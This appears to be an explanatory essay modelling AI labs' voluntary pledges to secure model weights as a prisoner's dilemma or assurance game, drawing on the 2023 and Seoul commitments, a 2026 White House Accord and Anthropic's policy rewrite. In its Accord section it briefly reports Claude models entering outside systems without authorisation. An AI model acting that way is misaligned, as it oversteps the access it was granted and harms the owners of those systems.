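# Voluntary Security Pledges by AI Labs as a Prisoner's Dilemma or an Assurance Game

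## Security pledges and the two games used to describe them

A security pledge is a voluntary public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to protect its models and computer systems to some standard. The leading labs, meaning the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, have made several such pledges since 2023. The most important files to protect are model weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model.

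Good security costs a lab money and slows its research, and a rival that spends less on security can use the savings to get ahead. Whether a lab keeps its pledge may therefore depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by breaking its pledge whatever its rival does, so both break their pledges, although both would do better if both kept them. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, each lab prefers to keep its pledge as long as its rival does the same, and the pledges fail only if one lab doubts that the other will keep its pledge.

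The choice of model matters for policy. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma will break a voluntary pledge unless something leaves them worse off for breaking it. In an assurance game, good reason to trust each other may be enough for labs to keep the pledge.

### Model weights and the cost of guarding them

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on specialised chips and gradually adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. The chips, electricity and research staff make this expensive, but the finished weights are just a large computer file, so copying them costs almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". It also calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, which a thief could exploit.

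Stolen weights give a foreign government a frontier model without paying to train it, and without the chips and researchers it may lack. The government can run the model on its own machines, where the lab cannot see what users ask or close an account. It can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. According to Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, the US government had already briefed the leading labs on cybersecurity.

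How much protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to get in. The RAND report covers 38 distinct ways of attacking a lab and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to the summary in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that a lab at SL1 can just about fend off amateurs, SL3 defends against organised cybercrime or disloyal insiders, and SL5 is for a lab that a state has made a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the top level into requirements, aims to plausibly stop the world's most capable cyber powers, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

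The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that no lab publishes its level. If this guess is roughly right, most labs were at least two levels below what they would need against a determined state attack.

Closing that gap costs money and slows research. A lab has to pay for security engineers, monitoring, staff vetting and hardened data centres. One or two of these are not enough, since RAND holds that avoiding serious gaps requires comprehensive use of a broad set of practices. Researchers work with weights every day to test a model, retrain it or prepare it for release, so ordinary experiments take longer when a lab restricts access to the weights, isolates the machines that hold them and reviews the software that runs there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for rules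 that are "productivity-optimised", which implies that security can interfere with the work.

A lab would spend something on security even without a pledge, because its model weights are a trade secret and the basis of its income. A pledge makes a difference only for protection beyond what the lab would buy anyway. The lab is tempted to cut corners on this extra protection because much of the benefit goes to others, including rival labs that would face a new competitor if the weights got out and members of the public whom a thief might harm.

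### What the labs promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The third of the eight commitments in the full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers model weights. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

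It is hard to say exactly what would break this promise. The insider-threat programme has to match the protection a company gives its other most valuable secrets, so the standard depends on the company's own practices. The text sets no security level, so "appropriately" could mean almost anything between SL1 and SL5. It also sets no deadline and gives no outsider the right to inspect anything.

The promise is also narrow. The version quoted above covers only generative models more powerful overall than the best the signing company has already produced. Ee and O'Brien quoted the July announcement as covering models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and under that wording a lab that trails the leaders might never train a model to which the promise applies. The promise also doesn't cover weights that a company publishes on purpose. Meta had released the weights of some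 of its most advanced models for anyone to download, and the commitments gave no guidance on when a company should do so. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters took effect. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear how much force such promises would have without new legislation.

Many of the same themes returned at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May, and the government had added more signatories by February 2025. The text in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This clause, part of a list of current best practices,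 repeats the heading of the 2023 commitment but omits the detail about access and storage.

At the Seoul summit, all 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. A safety framework is a lab's own written policy for handling severe risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, each framework was to explain when a risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep risk below that point. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

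Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are documents of this type. They generally call for stronger safeguards, including security for model weights, as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A framework can therefore be much more specific than a joint declaration. It is also easier to change, because the lab that wrote it can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The Seoul signatories had expected their approaches to evolve and had promised to explain any changes publicly.

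### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of those six companies were also among the first seven signatories of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft were also among those seven, but Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

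The Accord is about a page long. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quoted its four points, under which each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into technical systems;
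2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that repairs happen.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards, and they accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

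None of this deals with the theft of model weights. Cybersecurity appears as an area in which companies should monitor what their own models can do, so the concern is a model breaking into someone else's systems rather than an outsider breaking into the lab's. The Accord's opening, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), likewise calls for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". Infosecurity Magazine linked this emphasis to Anthropic's recent report of four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and to incidents that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

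A company could thus meet all four points and still guard its weights badly. The audits might in time extend to weights, or the regular meetings might produce a standard for them, but the first reported milestones for carrying out the Accord do not include the protection of weights. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They were to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and would aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by the same date. The standards concern the monitoring of model behaviour. For the protection of weights, the relevant pledges are still the joint promises of 2023 and 2024 and the labs' own frameworks.

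The Accord is still a useful example of how loosely labs and governments can word a pledge. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a writer who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer observed that the Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" act, which makes a breach impossible to prove, and that they used "will" only for their regular meetings. The writer also judged the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's.

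The CFIUS negotiator's main complaint was that the Accord does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives. How serious that is depends on what the incentives already were. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the signing that there was no conflict between innovation and safety, but Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Duball reported both remarks. Labs have little to gain from breaking a pledge if Huang is right about security as well, but they may have a great deal to gain if Pascal is right. The two games represent this disagreement as different payoffs for breaking a pledge.

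### Payoffs

Suppose two labs, A and B, have pledged the same level of security. Each either keeps the pledge or cuts corners, which means falling short of the pledged level to save money and time. Each decides without seeing what the other has done. This is roughly realistic, since outsiders can check little of a lab's security. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a lab, counting everything the lab cares about, including revenue, its place in the race and the danger of theft. The thief is not a player, but the payoffs already include the chance that an attack succeeds.

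Four letters stand for a lab's payoffs in the four possible situations. They are the initials of the payoffs' traditional names in the prisoner's dilemma literature.

- R, the reward, is what a lab gets when both keep. Here R = 4.
- T, the temptation, is what it gets when it alone cuts corners. Here T is either 5 or 3.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets when both cut corners. Here P = 2.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets when it alone keeps. Here S = 0.

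R is higher than P because both labs would rather pay for security than have both sets of weights exposed. S is the lowest because a lab that keeps the pledge alone pays the full cost and loses ground to its rival, while a thief can still take a comparable model from the rival's poorly guarded systems. The size of T is disputed. If the head start from cutting corners is worth more than the added risk, T is 5 and a lab does best when it cheats alone. If the risk outweighs the head start, T is 3 and a lab would rather both keep the pledge, even if it could cheat alone.

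The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any lab's finances. Only their order matters for finding the equilibria below, but their sizes will matter once a lab has to weigh probabilities. The model is also simplified, since in practice there are more than two labs, security comes in degrees, and the labs face the same decision repeatedly.

In each table the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5:

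| | B keeps | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

And this is the assurance game, with T = 3:

| | B keeps | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The tables are identical except that the 5s in the upper one become 3s in the lower one. In general, a prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S, and an assurance game has R > T ≥ P > S.

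### Finding the equilibria

Two ideas are enough to work out what the labs will do. A choice is dominant if it gives a lab a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other lab does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, shown as one cell of the payoff table, from which neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners is dominant. If B keeps, A gets 5 by cutting corners and 4 by keeping. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by keeping. B faces the same figures. Going through the cells one at a time gives the following:

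- **Both keep (4, 4).** Either lab can raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by cutting corners, so this is not an equilibrium.
- **A keeps, B cuts corners (0, 5).** A can go from 0 to 2 by cutting corners as well, so this is not an equilibrium.
- **A cuts corners, B keeps (5, 0).** B can go from 0 to 2 in the same way, so this is not an equilibrium either.
- **Both cut corners (2, 2).** A lab that switches to keeping drops from 2 to 0. Neither will switch, and this is the only equilibrium.

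Each lab ends up with 2 when both could have had 4. Trust would not help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will keep the pledge gets 5 by cheating and 4 by keeping it. The game takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

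The assurance game has no dominant choice. If B keeps, A gets 4 by keeping and 3 by cutting corners, so A should keep. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by keeping and 2 by cutting corners, so A should cut corners. The cells now come out differently:

- **Both keep (4, 4).** A lab that cuts corners drops from 4 to 3. Neither will switch, so this is an equilibrium.
- **A keeps, B cuts corners (0, 3).** A can go from 0 to 2 by cutting corners, and B can go from 3 to 4 by keeping. Both have a reason to switch, so this is not an equilibrium.
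- **A cuts corners, B keeps (3, 0).** The same holds with the labs reversed.
- **Both cut corners (2, 2).** A lab that switches to keeping drops from 2 to 0, so this is an equilibrium too.

Both labs prefer the equilibrium in which they keep their pledges, but the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two equilibria they will reach. A lab that cuts corners gets at least 2, while a lab that keeps its pledge may get 0. The name "stag hunt" comes from an example of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. A hunter does better to stay if he expects the others to stay, and to go after the hare if he expects someone to leave.

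Because (2, 2) is an equilibrium in both games, seeing two labs cut corners is not enough alone to tell which game they are in. They may have been willing to break their pledges whatever the other lab did, or they may have kept them if they had trusted each other.

Two other orderings of the same four payoffs sometimes come up in discussions of races between rivals. In chicken, where T > R > S > P, a lab does worst when both cut corners, so it does better to keep its pledge if it is certain its rival will cut corners. In deadlock, where T > P > R > S, both labs would rather cut corners together than keep their pledges together, so neither would benefit from a mutual pledge.

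## The prisoner's dilemma reading: why a lab would quietly cut corners

On the prisoner's dilemma reading, a lab's payoff is higher when it alone cuts corners (T) than when both labs keep their pledges (R). Wildeford applied this reading to AI companies' safety commitments in general in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He argued that a company that ignores safety while the others maintain it can move faster, spend less and perhaps capture market share, and concluded that voluntary commitments would probably have to become binding regulation.

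For security pledges, the argument has four premises:

1. Strict security slows research.
2. The fastest lab earns the most.
3. Much of the harm from stolen weights falls on people outside the lab.
4. A lab can hide a shortfall in its security.

How far each of these holds depends on the level of security the labs have pledged and on who might steal the weights.

### What strict security costs in speed

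Public figures for the staff hours or experiments that a lab loses to security are hard to find. The most detailed account of how security slows a lab's work comes from Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gave his personal view of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would protect its weights against state-backed thieves once its models reached certain capabilities, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. If the best-resourced states made weights a top target, he wrote, the necessary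 measures would seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company".

Lower levels of security cost much less. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. They include egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems and so make it harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) said that it had introduced the safeguards on its own and at "reasonable costs", but that the stronger measures in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

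Karnofsky and Anthropic were defending a decision to drop expensive requirements, so they had a reason to emphasize the expense. RAND had no such reason, but its view of SL5 also suggests that strong security is expensive. The premise is therefore strong for a pledge to withstand a determined state, but much weaker for a modest pledge. Keeping the 2023 promise of "an appropriately secure environment" might cost so little that no lab would gain much by breaking it.

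Labs also have to choose between kinds of security work. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights had led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. A lab could therefore fall short of a pledge on weights because it had put the effort into more useful security work, but an outsider would find it hard to tell this from cheating.

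### What a head start is worth

Slower research hurts a lab's income only if being first pays. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why it might. The first company to develop a technology can keep its methods secret, win customers who then find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. But a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists think these advantages are often larger than the leader's. The paper accepts that AI might have no first-mover advantage, but analyzes the more pessimistic cases in which it has at least a moderate one.

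Askell and colleagues also pointed out that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Some other models of AI development, such as that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, assume that the first team to build a powerful AI wins. In an indefinite race, speed still matters, especially when the gap between companies is small, but a company that falls behind one year can catch up the next.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports the premise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one delay in a reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead. In early June, however, Axios' *Anthropic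 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Axios credited the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz reported that revenue grew by 45% the following quarter, which was slow for Anthropic. He attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentioned customers' dislike of some data-retention rules and claims of a seasonal dip. A lab's revenue can apparently respond to the quality of its models within months. Still, a company that grows by 45% in a bad quarter can survive some delay, and nobody has shown how many weeks strict security would add to a new model's release or how much revenue each week of delay would lose.

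### Who pays for a theft

A lab whose weights are stolen may lose customers or face lawsuits. In a prospectus filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that intruders might access its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The possible intruders included states, disloyal staff and people hired under false identities.

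The thief may also harm people who are not the lab's customers, for example by using the model to help make a biological weapon. Economists call harm to people outside a business relationship a negative externality, and Askell and colleagues expected companies to spend too little on preventing it.

Amodei gave an example of how far the two losses can differ. He said that distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, was not a major commercial threat to Anthropic but had worrying implications for national security and safety. Stolen weights would give a thief a more complete copy than distillation can, but the theft might likewise harm national security and safety more than the lab's business if the thief were a foreign government with no interest in the lab's customers.

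Amodei says Anthropic nevertheless spends significant resources on preventing distillation. If so, a lab may care about harm to others even when its own sales are safe. Askell and colleagues assumed for much of their analysis that companies seek only profit, but called this a worst case and did not find it plausible. The people who run and work for AI companies also have other motives, which usually favour responsible development.

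Part of the harm would fall on rival labs, including any that had kept their pledges and paid for the extra security. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quoted a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. A disaster caused with stolen weights could have the same effect.

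### How a shortfall can stay hidden

Labs do not publish their security levels, and customers can't work them out for themselves. Askell and colleagues noted that customers can no more judge the safety of a complex AI system than that of aircraft software.

Even a lab's own staff may disagree about whether it has met its standard. Karnofsky described confusion within Anthropic about what ASL-3 security meant. Some people thought it should stop skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover theft by such employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without its egress bandwidth controls. If a standard is this ambiguous, a lab can fall short of the stricter reading without anyone being able to prove a breach.

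A lab has less need for secrecy if exposure would do it little harm. Wildeford observed that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments with few immediate consequences, and perhaps none if governments and the public are not paying attention.

### Adding up the payoffs

The numerical example shows how the four premises make T greater than R. The table starts from 4, a lab's payoff when both labs keep their pledges, and lists what changes in the other three situations.

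| | Money saved on security | Place in the race | Theft of own weights | Theft of rival's weights | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R = 4 |
| **It alone cuts corners** | +1 | +2 | −2 | 0 | T = 5 |
| **Both cut corners** | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | P = 2 |
| **It alone keeps** | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | S = 0 |

A lab that cuts corners while the other keeps the pledge saves 1 in security spending and gains a head start worth 2, but its greater risk of theft brings an expected loss of 2. Its payoff is 4 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 5, compared with 4 if both keep the pledge, so it does better by cheating. If both cut corners, neither gets a head start, and each is also harmed by the theft of the other's weights.

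The argument requires strict security to cost money or slow research. If it did neither, a lab would save nothing and gain no head start by neglecting it, and T would be 4 − 2 = 2. The argument can hold even if speed has no value. T would then fall to 3 in this example, but a lab could still be tempted to neglect security if the money saved were worth more than its own expected loss from theft.

The table leaves out harm to the public because the lab does not bear it. Suppose a theft would do a further 10 units of harm to the public. If the lab bore that harm too, T would drop from 5 to −5 and the lab would no longer be tempted to cut corners. The prisoner's dilemma reading therefore depends on the premise about outsiders whenever the public harm is large, and fear of large public harm is the main reason to want a pledge.

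But the argument fails if labs lose nothing from theft. T would then be 7, P 5 and S 1, which turns the game into deadlock. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, labs must lose enough from theft to prefer mutual security, but not so much that a lab would no longer gain by cheating alone.

Secrecy matters only when the loss from exposure would outweigh the gain from cutting corners. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering the shortfall and discovery would lower the lab's payoff by 4, the expected loss is 2 and T falls to 3. If discovery would reduce the payoff by less than 1, the lab would do better by cutting corners even if exposure were certain. A small gain from cheating is also one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues thought would help companies cooperate.

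### The objection that a thief takes the lead as well

A lab that cuts corners to get ahead also puts its new lead at risk, because it loses that lead if someone steals its best model. In the table, this would raise the expected loss from theft for a lab that cheats alone. If that loss rises from 2 to 4, T falls from 5 to 3. The other payoffs stay the same, since neither lab has a lead to lose when both cut corners, and the result is the assurance game.

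The damage to the lab depends on who steals the weights. A competitor could use them to win the lab's customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this possibility by recommending that labs treat each other as threats to their weights unless a credible safety regime binds them all. An intelligence service that wanted the model for its own use would do less commercial damage. The stolen model would also lose value as the lab released better ones.

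A lab also has to consider how much theft the pledged security would prevent. If a state could break in whether or not the lab kept its pledge, the risk from that state would give the lab no commercial reason to keep it. The objection is therefore strongest for security that would stop a likely commercial thief at a moderate cost. It is weaker for defences against the most capable states, because those defences are expensive, may still fail, and protect the public more than the lab's sales.

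### What Anthropic changed in RSP v3.0

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented case of a lab abandoning a security commitment while citing its competitors. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable, implying that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

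The old promise had always been conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed to an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic staff, in almost every conversation on the subject, had said to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

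Anthropic called its reason a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also said that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold and that the political climate was hostile to regulation.

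The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The main security measures are as follows:

| When AI could... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including their security controls | Guard against opportunistic theft of weights |
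| help better-resourced groups make new and far deadlier ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and share advice on specific threats with policymakers | Security roughly at SL4 |
| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious research projects on security, and keep central logs of all critical development work so that AI can search them for threats | Security roughly at SL4, even against leading states, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

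Anthropic kept its existing protections but did not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. Williams and Freund said the change weakened its future security commitments. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own, though they preferred an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep.

The policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all frontier competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and will delay its own models until it does. It will also delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make such a case, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make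 a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has sections for the industry-wide recommendations and these commitments.

### A temptation to cheat or a fear of keeping alone

Anthropic's stated reason for the change fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since in either one a lab that expects its rival to cut corners does better by cutting corners too. Evidence for the prisoner's dilemma would have to come from a lab that cut corners while it believed its rivals were keeping their pledges.

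A lab in an assurance game would match careful competitors, as Anthropic promises to do. But Anthropic itself would decide whether the evidence about its competitors was strong enough, and it expects to often lack the information to know. A lab that planned to cheat could therefore make the same promise with little risk of having to keep it.

Karnofsky's account of the old policy comes closer to showing a temptation to cut corners quietly. Under that policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause if it found that a model had crossed a higher danger threshold. He therefore felt enormous pressure to judge its models less capable, or its safeguards closer to adequate, than they were, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. The pressure came from the prospect of pausing alone, so his account does not show what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had been ready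 to pause too.

An earlier change to the policy is harder to explain by fear of competitors. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic widened the list of insiders whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The list had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it covered all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks in question, and it did not mention competitors. The change may have been an honest correction, as Anthropic maintained, but it also made an expensive standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

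Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the current situation. He thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one lab as an opportunity, so he did not regard the race as a coordination problem. His view suggests a game in which the labs have different payoffs. Suppose Anthropic has T = 3 and its rival has T = 5. The rival cuts corners whatever Anthropic does, so Anthropic gets 0 if it keeps its pledge and 2 if it cuts corners too. Both labs therefore cut corners, although Anthropic would have kept its pledge if its rival had done the same.

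## The assurance reading: why a lab would match its rivals

On the assurance reading, every leading lab has the payoffs that Anthropic has in that example, with R = 4 above T = 3. The argument for this ordering has three premises. The first is that a thief needs only one frontier model and will take it from whichever lab is easiest to rob, so a lab's own spending on security achieves less when a rival spends too little. The second is that a lab loses heavily if someone steals its weights, and the third is that no lab falls behind by paying for security if all of them pay.

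### One stolen model is enough

Suppose a foreign government wants a frontier model to help it design weapons. If lab A guards its weights well and lab B does not, the government can steal B's. A's security spending protects A's trade secrets but does not stop the government from getting a frontier model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same reasoning. It recommends a minimum level of security for each dangerous capability, but the company believes these recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. The company also sees limited benefit in guarding a model more strictly when other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

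The premise holds best when the leading models are roughly equal. A thief who wants the most capable model will not settle for one a year behind, so a lab with a clear lead remains a target even if its rivals guard their weights poorly.

A lab's own risk of theft also depends on its rivals. If A alone cuts corners, it becomes the easier target, and thieves who might have tried either lab will concentrate on A. If both cut corners, some of those thieves will go to B instead. So cutting corners is riskier for a lab when its rival does not.

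### How R comes out above T

The next table applies these premises to the common numbers. It starts from 4, the payoff when both labs keep their pledges, and counts two kinds of harm from theft. The first is the harm a lab suffers when a thief has any lab's frontier model, such as a new competitor or a regulatory backlash against the whole industry. This harm is 1 whether one lab or both are careless, because one stolen model is enough to cause it. The second is the further loss to a lab whose own weights are stolen.

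| | Money saved on security | Place in the race | Thief gets any frontier model | Further loss from theft of own weights | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R = 4 |
| **It alone cuts corners** | +1 | +2 | −1 | −3 | T = 3 |
| **Both cut corners** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | P = 2 |
| **It alone keeps** | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 | S = 0 |

A lab that cuts corners alone gains 3 in money and speed but expects to lose 4 from theft, so it ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it would get by keeping the pledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain was the same but the expected loss was only 2. The loss is larger here because the careless lab is the only easy target and has a lead that a thief can take.

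The 0 in the top row for a lab's place in the race reflects the premise that if both labs adopt strict security, it slows them equally and neither falls behind. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar point about safety in general in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. They wrote that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep cautious labs from being at a competitive disadvantage. They added that OpenAI's own pause in September had set it back against competitors.

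But their appeal does not show that OpenAI is in an assurance game. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome standards that bound everyone, since they too prefer 4 to 2. The premise also fails if a competitor stays outside the pledge, because two labs that slow down together can both lose customers to a third that does not.

### Interdependent security

Economists have studied the same problem in other industries. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal named it interdependent security in a 2003 paper that uses airline baggage as a leading example. In their model, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it does not rescreen bags transferred from other airlines. A careful airline can therefore lose an aircraft to a bomb that a careless one let through.

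Some deliberately simple numbers show the effect. Suppose that losing an aircraft costs 8 and screening costs 3. An airline that does not screen has a 50% chance of losing the aircraft to one of its own bags, and a careless partner adds a separate 50% chance. The value of screening depends on the partner:

- **The partner screens.** Screening removes a 50% chance of losing 8, which is worth 4. The airline should pay the 3.
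- **The partner does not screen.** The chance of losing the aircraft is 75% without screening and 50% with it. Screening is now worth only 2, so the airline should not pay.

Screening is worth less to an airline whose partner may let a bomb through anyway, because a bomb can destroy an aircraft only once. Kunreuther and Heal found that, for a wide range of costs and risks, a game between identical firms has two equilibria, one in which all of them invest in protection and one in which none does. In some cases, a firm's incentive to invest shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. But if a few firms start to invest, that can sometimes lead the others to invest too.

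One lab's carelessness probably does less to make another lab's security pointless than the airline example suggests. A bag checked with one airline can be transferred to another's aircraft, but breaking into lab B does not get a thief into lab A. Lab A suffers only the less direct consequences of the theft, and its security still protects its own secrets.

### Weakest link and total effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction that helps to show when the assurance reading fails. He imagined an island whose residents each build a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. A resident has no reason to build higher than the lowest neighbour, but may have good reason to match neighbours who build high.

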